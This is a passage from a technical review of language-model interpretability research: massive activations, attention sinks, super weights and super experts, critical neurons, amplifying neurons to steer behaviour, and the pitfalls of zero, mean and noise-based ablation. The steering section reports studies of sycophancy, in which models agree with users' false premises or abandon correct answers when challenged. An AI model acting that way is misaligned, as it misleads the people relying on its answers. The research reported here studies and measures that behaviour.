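Wang et al. (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, gave a similar account based on a different analysis. They approximated parts of the model by matrices and found that a token's vector becomes very long when it aligns with the input direction that the matrix amplifies most. They also found that this happens differently for the first token than for later tokens, so one chain may not describe every massive activation in a model.

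### Does the model need the activation or the sink?

Attention sinks and massive activations usually occur at the same tokens, and Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded that the activations cause the sinks. In Llama 2 7B, attention concentrates on those tokens starting in the layer after the massive activations appear.

The order of events fits this. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that the massive activation appears two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. However, holding the three largest coordinates at zero or at their median showed that the sink depends on the activation in some architectures but not in others.

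Training experiments separate massive activations from attention sinks more clearly. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that changing the normalisation can suppress massive activations while the sinks remain, and that either can be removed without making the model worse at predicting text. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) summarises a similar result from Chen and colleagues (2026), who suppressed massive activations but not sinks by weakening the gradients that reach the values in attention during training. A sink can therefore form without a massive activation, although a model already trained with massive activations may still depend on them.

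Massive activations can also form without attention. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found them in two kinds of image classifier that have no attention. They suggest that a very large coordinate keeps each layer's input far from the points where the layer's units switch on or off, so small changes to the input have simpler effects. Their proof assumes units that output zero for any negative input, and most current language models do not use such units.

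The same study shows that the damage can be partial. Setting the six largest activations of Pythia-160M to zero lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token from 41.2 to 21.1 per cent, while zeroing six random ones lowered it only to 40.6 per cent. In a small GPT model that the researchers trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the four largest activations lowered accuracy from 63.5 to 26.0 per cent. Both models still did better than guessing, so the total collapse of some larger models does not necessarily occur in small ones.

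### Why they form, and whether a model can do without them

Chance seems to determine which coordinate ends up with the massive activation. McClendon and colleagues examined three versions of Pythia-410M that differ only in the random seed used for training. The three largest coordinates at the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in the first version, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the first version, those three coordinates were the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and remained so. The timing study above lists the same three for its Pythia model, so two groups found them independently. If critical neurons carry massive activations, retraining a model from a different seed should also change which neurons are critical.

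The size of the activations depends partly on weight decay, a routine training method that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. When McClendon and colleagues continued a run without weight decay, the typical activation kept growing, whereas it shrank in runs that kept the decay. The peak size of the massive activation was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay strength, so quadrupling the decay would halve the peak. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) had tracked the growth of massive activations in nine Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. A single five-parameter formula described how the ratio of the largest to the median activation changed over training in nearly every layer.

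Chen and colleagues propose that the growth protects the sink token from large updates during training. Many later tokens attend to the sink, so it collects gradients from all of them. Normalisation divides the gradient that passes back through it by the size of the token's vector, so a larger vector means smaller updates. In McClendon and colleagues' own model of 51 million parameters, this protection depended on the size of the whole vector. Removing the largest coordinate changed that size by only about 5 per cent, because the other large coordinates supplied the rest. In such a model, losing any single coordinate would not weaken this protection enough to be catastrophic.

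Models can learn language without massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model in which every attention head had an extra learned key and value that did not depend on the text. Heads could use this pair as a sink, and no massive activations formed. A standard GPT-2 and one with an extra sink token at the start of the text performed as well as this model, but both developed massive activations. McClendon and colleagues report that Park and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with an optimiser other than Adam, and that it did not develop the usual outliers either.

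### Why a large weight need not be a super weight

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set super weights to zero in five models, and all five collapsed. Setting the largest weights to zero in another five models had no effect. The table shows three models from each group.

| Model | Weights set to zero | How they were selected | WikiText-2 perplexity before | After |
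|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | Yu and colleagues' list | 13.09 | 47,951 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | Yu and colleagues' list | 9.48 | 3,543 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | Yu and colleagues' list | 7.44 | Infinite |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | Size of the weight | 11.96 | 11.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | Size of the weight | 12.21 | 12.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | Size of the weight | 24.08 | 24.04 |

Subramanian and colleagues conclude that not all language models have super weights. Their experiment does not establish this, because they never searched the unaffected models for activation spikes, and those models could have super weights that are not among their largest weights. Yu and colleagues had already found that Llama-7B hardly suffered from losing 7,000 other large weights, some of them larger than the super weight. Qin and colleagues made Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a close relative of one of the unaffected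 models, collapse by masking four neurons, so that model depends on a few coordinates, whether or not any single weight is responsible for them.

A weight's contribution is proportional to the activation it multiplies. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct are about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B. But a weight of 1.20 multiplied by an activation of 0.5 would add only 0.6 to the coordinate it writes to, while a weight of 0.83 multiplied by an activation of 500 would add 415. For a weight to be a super weight, later layers must also depend on that coordinate, and no other weight can supply the same value. The inputs to OLMo-1B's important weights are consistent. Across 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes every time.

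Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, reached the same conclusion about size with a different ranking, which multiplies each weight by the gradient of the model's loss with respect to that weight. Zeroing about 1,500 weights with extreme scores on this ranking reduced Llama-3.2-3B's results to near zero on most of their tests, while zeroing the same number chosen by size alone or by gradient alone did far less harm.

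They probably found different weights from Yu and colleagues, since theirs were mostly in the last layers and super weights are mostly in early ones. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and small changes to a massive activation have little effect. In the example at the start of this section, lowering coordinate j from 800 to 792 would leave it at 64 after normalisation, and the others would still be about 0.04. Lowering it to zero would multiply the others by 25. A ranking by gradient can therefore miss the coordinates whose removal would make the model collapse. This may be why Qin and colleagues did little damage when they masked neurons with large gradients, and why Lu and colleagues had to mask at least 1,000 neurons in InstructBLIP after ranking them partly by gradient.

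### Super experts

Many recent models replace a layer's single feed-forward block with a large set of smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a router picks a few experts to use. In such a mixture-of-experts model, a super weight could affect only the tokens that the router sends to its expert.

The same kind of dependence still occurs. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (ICLR 2026), Su, Li and colleagues removed three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the model began to write repetitive, uninformative text. The down-projections of these "super experts" output extreme values, which become massive activations in the residual stream. Removing these experts also made the attention sinks collapse. The researchers found super experts in several openly available models, and their positions did not change with the data or with later training.

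A small test by the company Ceramic AI suggests that single weights cause the collapse in at least one case. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) adapted Yu and colleagues' search to cover every expert in four mixture-of-experts models. He counted a weight as a candidate if both its input and its output exceeded 50. All four models had candidates, but only Qwen3 stopped writing coherent text without them. Its three super weights were in the same three experts that Su, Li and colleagues had identified, and deleting them reduced attention to the first token.

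Wesel published the test on the company's website without peer review. His example texts somewhat exaggerate the damage because he sampled at a temperature of 2.0, which makes unlikely tokens much more common. At ordinary settings, the damaged model often ended its reply immediately. It still scored above chance on 570 multiple-choice questions. Wesel suspects that Qwen3 differs from the other models because its training balances the load between experts less strictly, but he did not test this.

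His search also found spikes that appeared with Yu and colleagues' demonstration prompt but not in the average over 100 varied prompts. One prompt may therefore be enough to find candidates, but confirming them requires more than one.

### Are critical neurons massive activations under another name?

The strongest evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose language model descends from Llama 2 7B. Lu and colleagues made it collapse by masking four output coordinates, two in layer 1 and two in layer 30, counting from zero. Llama 2 7B creates massive activations at two coordinates in layer 1 and removes them in layer 30. The four masked neurons are therefore very probably those same two coordinates in each layer. Most of Qin and colleagues' critical neurons are also in early or late down-projections.

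Massive activations would also explain why Qin and colleagues' search finds the same neurons for almost any text, since the size of these activations hardly depends on the input. If the added noise removed a neuron's massive activation, that neuron's importance score would be in the hundreds or thousands, far above the score of any ordinary neuron.

Qin and colleagues nevertheless say they have ruled out scale outliers. Their test at different numerical precisions does not exclude large activations, and their scaling results are evidence against the claim. Reversing the sign of the critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct did far less harm than masking them, which suggests that size matters more than sign, though Qin and colleagues do not draw this inference.

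Reversing a coordinate that dominates the first token's key would reverse its contribution to every attention score, which should weaken or destroy the attention sink. Yet perplexity rose only about fivefold. Losing the sink may explain that rise, but the collapse after masking is probably due more to normalisation.

Qin and colleagues also list five differences between their work and Yu and colleagues', but none shows that the two groups found different things. They argue that changing single weights only reduces accuracy, whereas masking neurons destroys language ability. But Llama-7B wrote gibberish without its super weight, and Llama-3-8B reached infinite perplexity after losing three weights. They also describe Yu and colleagues' search as manual, although Wesel automated it with a simple threshold. The other three differences are what each group intervened on, how it made the discovery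 and whether it tested combinations.

Two results fit this explanation less well. In models of about 70 billion parameters, masking the 1,000 neurons with the largest activations did little damage, although neurons with massive activations should have ranked at the top. They may have ranked lower if the ranking used signed values, because many massive activations are negative, including both of those in Llama 2 13B. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct also kept working as long as any one of its four critical neurons remained. If two of the four created the massive activations and the other two removed them, as seems to be the case in LLaVA, masking the two that created them should have been enough to make the model collapse. All four may have created them in this model.

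Single weights and very large activations may not explain the collapse for every set of neurons. Masking 45 neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct raised perplexity only to 101, which looks more like the effect of losing many moderately important neurons together. Keystone neurons are also too numerous and too widely spread for massive activations to explain most of them, although a hidden unit such as number 7003 in Llama-7B might well be a keystone neuron.

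Super-neurons do not behave much like super weights or massive activations. Masking certain super-neurons had less effect than masking neurons with fewer features, whereas setting massive activations to zero is disastrous in many models. Amplification also gives different results, though the comparison is rough because Gong and colleagues used factors of up to 20 and measured something else. When Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by up to 3, the models changed very little, and Llama-7B's average accuracy rose from 70.1 to 70.5 per cent in the amplified version they report.

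Super-neurons could still be outliers of the older kind, coordinates with fairly large values at most tokens. The timing study lists coordinates 138, 378 and 447 as the sites of massive activations in GPT-2. Gong and colleagues used GPT-2 small. If the timing study did too, anyone with the feature counts from Gong and colleagues could check whether these three coordinates are super-neurons, and whether GPT-2's outlier features are too.

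The most informative experiment on critical neurons would run Qin and colleagues' search on a model without massive activations, such as the GPT-2 with additional keys and values. If masking a handful of neurons still made that model collapse, massive activations could not be the whole explanation.

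## Can amplifying a few neurons change one behaviour and leave the rest intact?

Amplifying a few neurons can change a chosen behaviour without severely damaging a model's language, but most studies that measured other abilities found some loss. The test that showed the largest gain could not have detected the most likely side effect.

The neurons in this section have a narrower role than critical neurons, which matter whatever the text and which researchers found by checking whether the model collapsed. Researchers select the neurons here because they respond to one task, language or emotion, or push the output towards one answer. They then amplify the neurons, usually by a factor of about 2, and check whether the behaviour changes.

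The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists three results needed to support a claim about steering: the effect on the target behaviour at several strengths, the effect on behaviours that should stay the same, and any general loss of ability. Most of the studies below report only one or two of these.

### Choosing the neurons

Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026), in *Selective Neuron Amplification*, used the simplest method. They subtracted each neuron's average activation on neutral sentences from its average on task examples, such as arithmetic problems, and selected the neurons with the largest differences. They worked with GPT-2 Small and Medium, although their main runs cover 24 layers, which only Medium has. It is unclear which vector they changed, because they count 4,096 neurons per layer, the number of hidden units, but scale values at the feed-forward block's output,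 which has only 1,024 coordinates.

A neuron can be more active on French than on neutral text and still respond to Italian. To find more selective neurons, Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, measured how often each hidden unit was active in each of 18 languages. With pₖ for the share of tokens in language k on which the unit is active, they computed

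qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + … + p₁₈)

H = −Σ qₖ · log qₖ

The entropy H is low when a unit is active mainly in one language. It is 0 for a unit active only on French and reaches its maximum, 2.89, for a unit equally active in all 18 languages. The researchers left out units rarely active in any language and kept the 1 per cent with the lowest entropy. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also used entropy to select hidden units for six emotions and four rhetorical devices in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*

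In *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?*, Song, He and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to find neurons for whole tasks. They used gradients to measure how strongly the model's loss depends on the gate-projection weights, counting only the loss at special tokens that separate the parts of a prompt.

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, estimated how much each hidden unit contributes to one particular choice. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, the choice is between "No" and "Yes" as the first word of the reply. They ran the model on prompts with a false premise and on matching prompts with a true one. The contribution of hidden unit n is

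Iₙ = cₙ · Δaₙ

where Δaₙ is the difference between the unit's activations on the two prompts. The coupling cₙ is the amount that an activation of 1 adds directly to the score of "No" relative to "Yes". It depends only on the weights:

cₙ = d · Dₙ

Here Dₙ is the unit's column of the down-projection, and d is the unembedding vector of "No" minus that of "Yes".

Suppose a hidden unit has a coupling of 0.5, and its activation is 3 on the prompt with the false premise and 1 on the prompt with the true one. Its contribution is 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1. A unit contributes nothing if its coupling is zero or its activation is the same on both prompts. The formula covers only a unit's direct effect, not how later layers respond to it.

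The studies also differ in how many neurons they changed and by how much.

| Behaviour | Model | Neurons amplified | Change in activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, poetry, code and logic | GPT-2 Medium | 3 to 25 in one layer | Multiplied by 1.1 to 2.4 |
| Correcting a false premise | Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3-4B | 10 hidden units | Multiplied by 2 |
| Output language | Six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters | The most selective units for one language | Set to a fixed high value |
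| Emotion and rhetoric | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | The most selective 1 per cent of units | Raised by a multiple of a typical value |
| Eight language tasks | Llama-2-7b-chat | 17,613 hidden units (5 per cent) | Multiplied by 1.5 or 2 |

### Correcting false premises

The largest gain came from doubling the activations of ten hidden units in Qwen3.5-2B. Liu and colleagues gave the model 200 prompts with false premises from TruthfulQA, a collection of common misconceptions. It corrected 103 of them (52 per cent) before the change and 176 (88 per cent) after. In Qwen3-4B, doubling ten units raised corrections from 49 to 63 per cent on the same prompts. The 4B model gained more on the 16 prompts the researchers had used to select the neurons (from 9 corrections to 14) and on 50 further prompts (from 22 to 36). Multiplying the activations by 5 made the text less coherent.

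Some of the gain may be a general bias towards disagreeing. All of these prompts contain a false premise, so a model that answered "No" to everything would score 100 per cent. Liu and colleagues chose the neurons for their influence on "No" versus "Yes", and they do not report how the amplified models responded to true premises. In the example above, doubling the unit adds 1.5 to the score of "No" on the false premise and 0.5 on the true one. If "Yes" had led by less than 0.5 on the true premise, the model would now reject a correct statement.

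Masking suggests that these neurons affect how a reply opens more than they affect what the model knows. With ten of them masked, Qwen3.5-2B agreed that London is the capital of France, then wrote that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and that the French capital is Paris. The number of corrections it made on the 200 prompts fell to zero.

Masking also helped the model keep its correct answers in a second test, where a user challenged them. The unmodified model gave in on 11 of 30 questions, and with 20 neurons masked it gave in on none. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons make the model second-guess a claim, which helps it correct a user's mistake but also leads it to abandon its own correct answers. If so, amplifying the neurons twofold should make the model give in more often when challenged, but they do not report testing this.

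Other models depend less on a small group of neurons. Masking 200 neurons reduced the score difference between "No" and "Yes" by 81 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B but by only 5 per cent in SmolLM3-3B.

### Do the effects of several neurons add up?

If neurons act independently, researchers can select a group by ranking its members one at a time. Liu and colleagues tested this by masking neurons i and j separately and then together. With ΔF for the change in the score difference between the two possible answers, the violation of additivity is

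ε = |ΔFᵢⱼ − ΔFᵢ − ΔFⱼ| / |ΔFᵢⱼ|

If two neurons lower the difference by 1.0 and 0.5 separately and by 1.53 together, ε is 0.03 / 1.53, or about 0.02. The mean ε in Qwen3-4B was 0.022, so the effects of paired neurons were almost additive. However, that mean covers only pairs in which at least one neuron had a clearly measurable effect, and the researchers had selected these neurons for their influence on refusals, not sycophancy.

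Hidden units in the same layer cannot change each other's activations, because they all compute from the same input. A unit in an earlier layer can change the activation of one in a later layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, ε averaged 0.064 for pairs in the same layer and 0.259 for pairs in different layers. In Qwen3.5-2B, where amplification had its largest benefit, the effects of single neurons were too small for the test to be informative.

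Two neurons can appear to cooperate even when their effects on a model's scores simply add. In Qwen3.5-2B, masking one sycophancy neuron changed the model's response to one prompt, masking another changed its responses to two, and masking both changed its responses to five, so Liu and colleagues describe the neurons as cooperative. But suppose "No" outscores "Yes" by 1.0 on a prompt and each neuron adds 0.6 to that lead. Masking either neuron leaves "No" ahead by 0.4, so the answer changes only when both are masked, which puts "Yes" ahead by 0.2.

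The effects of critical neurons are far from additive. Applying the same formula to the logarithm of perplexity gives an ε of about 0.99 for the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

### Large percentages of small probabilities

Akhtar and colleagues tried 2,016 combinations of layer, number of neurons and scaling factor on each of twelve tasks. In the five tasks where the correct token started with a probability below 0.07, its probability rose by 27.85 per cent on average. In the seven where it started above 0.10, gains rarely exceeded 7 per cent. The researchers conclude that amplification helps when a model has an ability but uses it too weakly.

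These percentages are relative changes in probability, not gains in accuracy. On the arithmetic tasks, the correct token's initial probability was between 0.003 and 0.026. A gain of 27.85 per cent would raise 0.026 to 0.033. The highest reported gain, 70.3 per cent, would raise it to 0.044, so the model would still produce the correct token less than one time in twenty. In a preliminary test on Pythia-160M, the average gain on arithmetic was 179 per cent, but the initial probabilities were no higher than 0.0032.

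Relative changes also tend to be larger for tasks with low starting probabilities. If amplification multiplied the odds of the correct token by 1.28 in every task, a token with a probability of 0.01 would gain about 28 per cent, while one with a probability of 0.4 would gain only 15 per cent. The code tasks gained even less, 3.2 per cent on average, so this does not explain the whole difference. But code gained more than arithmetic in absolute terms. The code tasks had starting probabilities of 0.32 to 0.51, so a 3.2 per cent gain is between 1.0 and 1.6 percentage points, while the 27.85 per cent gain on arithmetic is at most 0.7 points.

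Akhtar and colleagues recommend checking the correct answer's starting probability before deciding whether to amplify. This is possible in an experiment, but not for someone who doesn't already know the answer. They also report no comparison with random neurons. With 2,016 settings per task, a few would probably look good by chance.

Their test on film reviews did measure accuracy. GPT-2 Medium labelled 200 reviews as positive or negative, and was right on only 34.8 per cent of the 66 where it was least certain. Amplifying sentiment neurons by a factor of about 12 raised this by up to 59.1 percentage points, to about 94 per cent. Reversing every answer would have given 65.2 per cent, so amplification must have pushed different reviews in different directions. The researchers had found ten neurons for positive reviews and ten for negative ones, but they do not explain which they amplified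 for each review. The test would be fair if they amplified both groups, but not if they chose the group by the correct label, because that would give the model the answer.

### A substitute for an instruction

Rahmanisa and colleagues amplified language neurons by fixing each one at the highest average activation it had reached on any sentence in its language. This shifted the model towards the target language in over 90 per cent of cases, but they counted any increase, however small, in the probability of the answer in the target language relative to the same answer in the original language. A case could therefore count as a shift without the model switching languages. On Indonesian prompts, Gemma-2-2B shifted towards English in every case, whether the researchers amplified its English neurons or set them to zero.

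The researchers asked models to translate from English, using prompts that either named the target language or left it out. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. When the prompt named French, the 7-billion-parameter SeaLLMs-v3 scored 30.5, and amplifying its French neurons lowered the score by 1.4. When the prompt did not name the language, amplification raised the score from 0.3 to 25.0. Amplification seems to have made the model write in French without making it a better translator. The effect varied between models, and Gemma-2-9B gained only 4 points when the prompt did not name the language.

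On knowledge and reasoning tests, the effect of amplification depended on whether the neurons matched the question's language. The table shows the lowest and highest average change in accuracy across six models, in percentage points.

| Test | Neurons for the same language | Neurons for another language |
|---|---|---|
| Include-lite (knowledge) | +0.2 to +1.0 | −1.0 to +0.5 |
| XWinograd (reasoning) | −0.8 to +1.3 | −7.2 to −3.4 |
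| XCOPA (reasoning) | −0.4 to +0.1 | −6.0 to −1.4 |

Amplifying the matching neurons made little difference on average, although some languages gained more. Amplifying mismatched neurons clearly harmed reasoning but had less effect on the knowledge test.

### Needing a neuron is not the same as needing more of it

Song and colleagues found that masking task-specific neurons had a strong effect and amplifying them had almost none. When they masked or nearly silenced the neurons for a task, average accuracy on that task fell from 56.8 to 13.8 per cent. When they amplified the same neurons, average accuracy was 54.0 per cent, slightly below both the original level and the 55.5 per cent they measured after amplifying random neurons. Accuracy fell on three of the eight tasks and rose on five, mostly by very little. The best result was a rise from 54.4 to 59.5 per cent in judging whether one event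 caused another.

These neurons, too, affected tasks other than their own. Masking them lowered average accuracy on the other tasks from 56.8 to 26.8 per cent. Amplifying the neurons for classifying emotions raised accuracy on question answering by about 10 per cent of its original value, but accuracy on emotion classification by only 1 per cent. Amplification did little harm to general language ability, even though it changed thousands of hidden units at once. Perplexity on a set of instructions was 3.48 before amplification and at most 3.62 after it.

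When Zheng and colleagues set emotion and rhetoric neurons to zero, accuracy rose for eight of the ten labels, by up to 10.7 percentage points for humour. The researchers suspect that other neurons compensated. They then developed a method that weakens neurons instead of silencing them, and accuracy fell for all ten labels, by 4 to 14 points. But this method also selects neurons differently, and it strengthens the masking whenever accuracy on a separate development set has not fallen. The drop on new test data shows that the effect generalises, but not that the original neurons were necessary.

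Zheng and colleagues steered the model by adding to each neuron's activation a multiple of its average activation on sentences of the target type. The model then gave the target label to more sentences of other types. This shows that the neurons influence the label, but each such change is an error, such as labelling a sad sentence as happy.

*Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence that amplification can improve recognition. In three models that process speech, amplifying the neurons for an emotion raised accuracy on that emotion by about 2 to 3 percentage points, while amplifying random neurons had almost no effect. Weaker amplification barely changed accuracy on other emotions on average, but stronger amplification began to affect them too.

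### Side effects on other abilities

Amplifying neurons for one task can impair another task without the reverse happening. When Akhtar and colleagues multiplied 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 of GPT-2 Medium by 2.5, the fluency of its poetry fell by 8 to 12 percentage points. Amplifying poetry neurons in layer 21 had no meaningful effect on arithmetic. The researchers attribute this difference to the order of the layers, because a change in layer 8 carries through the later layers, including layer 21, whereas the model has done most of the work on an arithmetic problem before it reaches layer 21.

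The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Akhtar and colleagues do not explain how they scored fluency, and elsewhere they write that the same intervention in layer 8 has almost no effect on poetry. An effect on poetry could also come from disturbing layer 8 in general. Amplifying 15 random neurons there, with equally large activations, would test this.

A more complete approach is to steer one behaviour at a time and measure all of them each time. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) does this for three open models. It first finds how far each behaviour can be steered before the text deteriorates, then measures how much every other behaviour changes within that range. Song and colleagues make a similar comparison of eight tasks, but include no open-ended behaviours such as sycophancy.

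### When a moderate push helps

Amplification has worked best where the model was already close to the desired output. Qwen3.5-2B corrected about half of the false premises without amplification, and SeaLLMs-v3 could already translate into French but did not identify that as the task. In both cases, making one option more likely was enough. Amplifying task neurons in Llama-2-7b-chat added little, perhaps because each prompt already contained five worked examples that indicated the task.

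Amplifying neurons that help with some inputs does harm when the input calls for something else. For example, amplifying French neurons helps a model write French but hinders it when it answers a question in another language. Amplifying the same neurons for every input is therefore unlikely to leave other abilities intact. Amplifying them only for suitable inputs should avoid much of the harm, but this requires a reliable way to recognise those inputs.

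The right strength may also differ between neurons. In *From Heads to Neurons* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, learning a separate scaling factor for each neuron worked better than using one factor for all. Scaling a single neuron is sometimes enough to change a model's answer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a neuron that helps a model name the capital of a state. By scaling this neuron by a factor between 0 and 2, the researchers could make the state the most likely answer instead of the capital in most of their examples.

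### How these neurons differ from super-neurons

Super-neurons are notable for their broad effects, regardless of what their features represent. The neurons in this section are each linked to a particular task, language or choice, and most are hidden units, which super-neurons are not.

If amplifying a broad neuron strengthens many features at once, it should also have more side effects. A comparison by Rahmanisa and colleagues is consistent with this. They also amplified less selective hidden units, which were active on every sentence in a language and often in several languages. This generally lowered performance, even in the matching language. But these units far outnumbered the more selective ones, so their breadth may not have caused the drop.

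A neuron that is active only on French could still take part in hundreds of features that distinguish French words, topics and grammatical forms. The entropy of its activity across languages would not reveal this, and none of these studies counted the features of the neurons they amplified.

GPT-2 Small would be a good model for testing whether amplifying output coordinates connected to more features causes more side effects, since researchers have already counted features there and Akhtar and colleagues' method applies to it. One could select output coordinates that respond to arithmetic, group them by number of connected features, and amplify groups with equally large activations. If the number of features matters, amplifying the groups with more features should worsen the model's poetry more for the same gain in arithmetic.

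## How far can these experiments be trusted to explain a model?

Masking tests whether a model needs a neuron, and amplification tests whether the neuron can drive the output. Both can reliably show that a particular change to a model has a particular effect, but neither shows on its own what the neuron does when the model runs unmodified. The results also depend on the value that replaces the activation and on how the researchers chose the neuron. For super-neurons, they also depend on the sparse autoencoder (SAE) used to count features.

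### When two neurons back each other up

Suppose neurons A and B both have an activation of 1, and a later layer passes on only the larger of the two. Masking A (setting it to 0) has no effect because B still supplies a 1, but multiplying A by 5 raises the result to 5. A can therefore change the result even though it wasn't needed to produce the original one. If the later layer passes on the smaller activation instead, masking A reduces the result to 0, while amplifying A leaves it at 1.

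| Change | Result if the larger activation counts | Result if the smaller activation counts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| A masked | 1 | 0 |
| A and B masked | 0 | 0 |
| A multiplied by 5 | 5 | 1 |
| A and B multiplied by 5 | 5 | 5 |

A transformer can compute either result. For example, the larger of A and B is A plus the amount, if any, by which B exceeds A, and a single hidden unit can compute that amount.

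If two neurons, A and B, are redundant and only the larger activation affects the output, a ranking based on masking one neuron at a time puts both at the very bottom, although together they control the output. Masking neurons in pairs would reveal this, but the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Small have 9,216 output coordinates, which make about 42 million pairs. Qin and colleagues partly avoid the problem by masking a growing group of neurons, but they only test groups from the top of their ranking, so they can still miss a redundant pair further down.

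Real neurons show both patterns. Some super-neurons have little effect when masked but a large effect when amplified, although self-repair and the larger step taken in amplification could also explain this. Masking the task neurons that Song and colleagues found in Llama-2-7b-chat ruined performance, while amplifying them hardly changed it.

### What should replace the activation?

Replacing an activation can do damage in two ways, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the activation's information about the text from the input to later layers, while spoofing gives those layers false information. Suppose a component indicates which of two answers is correct. Without that information, the model should give each answer a probability of 50 per cent. But if an experimenter inserts the component's activation from a prompt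 with the opposite answer, the model may give the wrong answer a probability close to 100 per cent, so spoofing can do much more damage than deletion.

To measure the effect of deleting a component with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson replace its output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones. They call this optimal ablation. The constant carries no information about the particular text, and no other replacement that ignores the text does less damage to the predictions on average.

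Researchers compared the methods on all 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". For reference, they also inserted activations from the same sentences with different names, which removes the information about the original names and changes little else.

| Replacement | Average damage | Rank correlation with the reference | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of this damage (median component) |
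|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Activation from another input | 0.0559 | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 | 100% |

By this measure, about 89 per cent of the damage from zeroing the median component comes from inserting the value zero rather than from removing information. Zero ablation's ranking of the components also agrees least with the reference ranking. These results come from one task and from whole attention heads and blocks, so they may not hold for single neurons.

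Zeroing the massive activations in Llama 2 7B ruins the model, but setting them to their mean does not. Nearly all the damage therefore comes from spoofing, which means giving later layers an abnormal value, rather than from removing information about the input. A study that used only zero ablation could easily mistake a coordinate with massive activations for one that is central to processing language.

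Replacing an activation with its mean can also mislead. Suppose a coordinate is 800 on the first token and 1 on each of 99 others. Its mean is about 9, and inserting 9 everywhere would remove the massive activation almost as thoroughly as inserting zero. Li and Janson avoid this by computing a separate mean for each token position. They also leave the first token unchanged, because its activation is the same for every text and it can serve as an attention sink. Qin and colleagues could repeat their experiment, masking critical neurons at every token except the first. If the model kept working, the original collapse very probably came from disrupting the massive activation at the first token. If it still collapsed, disrupting massive activations at later tokens could be responsible, since some models also have them at the first full stop or line break.

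Zero and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablating the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Setting the heads to zero lowered performance on GSM8K by 40.6 per cent, and setting them to their mean lowered it by 36.3 per cent. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6 per cent. As a precaution, researchers can run their main experiments with both methods, as in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

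Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) appear to provide stronger reassurance in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They studied coordinates of the residual stream, the same kind of neuron as some super-neurons. For each of 67 grammatical patterns, they masked the 1 per cent of coordinates that responded most differently to correct and incorrect sentences. In five of seven models, the damage from zero ablation correlated with the damage from mean ablation at 0.988 or higher.

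This agreement shows less than it seems to, because the two interventions were practically identical in those five models. As Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe it, their mean is a single average over all coordinates in all layers, rather than a separate one for each coordinate, and in those models it was around one ten-thousandth or less. In GPT-2 XL, where the mean often differed clearly from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

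### Noise can change the ranking

Adding noise to a model's input has similar problems. Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested activation patching in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. This technique puts an activation from an intact run into a run on a corrupted prompt to see whether the correct answer returns. They corrupted prompts either by adding strong noise to the embeddings of key tokens or by swapping those tokens for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". When they restored feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL, the largest effect was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped tokens. In GPT-2 Small, the two corruption methods identified different attention heads.

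Noise seems to disrupt the model's mechanisms as well as remove information. On intact prompts about two people, certain heads in GPT-2 Small gave 58 per cent of their attention to the correct name. Swapping a name redirected their attention to the other person. With noise, they gave 26 per cent to the correct name and 21 per cent to the other. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces inputs unlike anything in training, and they have the same concern about ablation.

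Qin and colleagues' ranking may have the same weakness, because it is based on noise. Unsuitable noise could make them miss important neurons or mask more neurons than necessary, but it could not cause the collapse, which comes from the masking.

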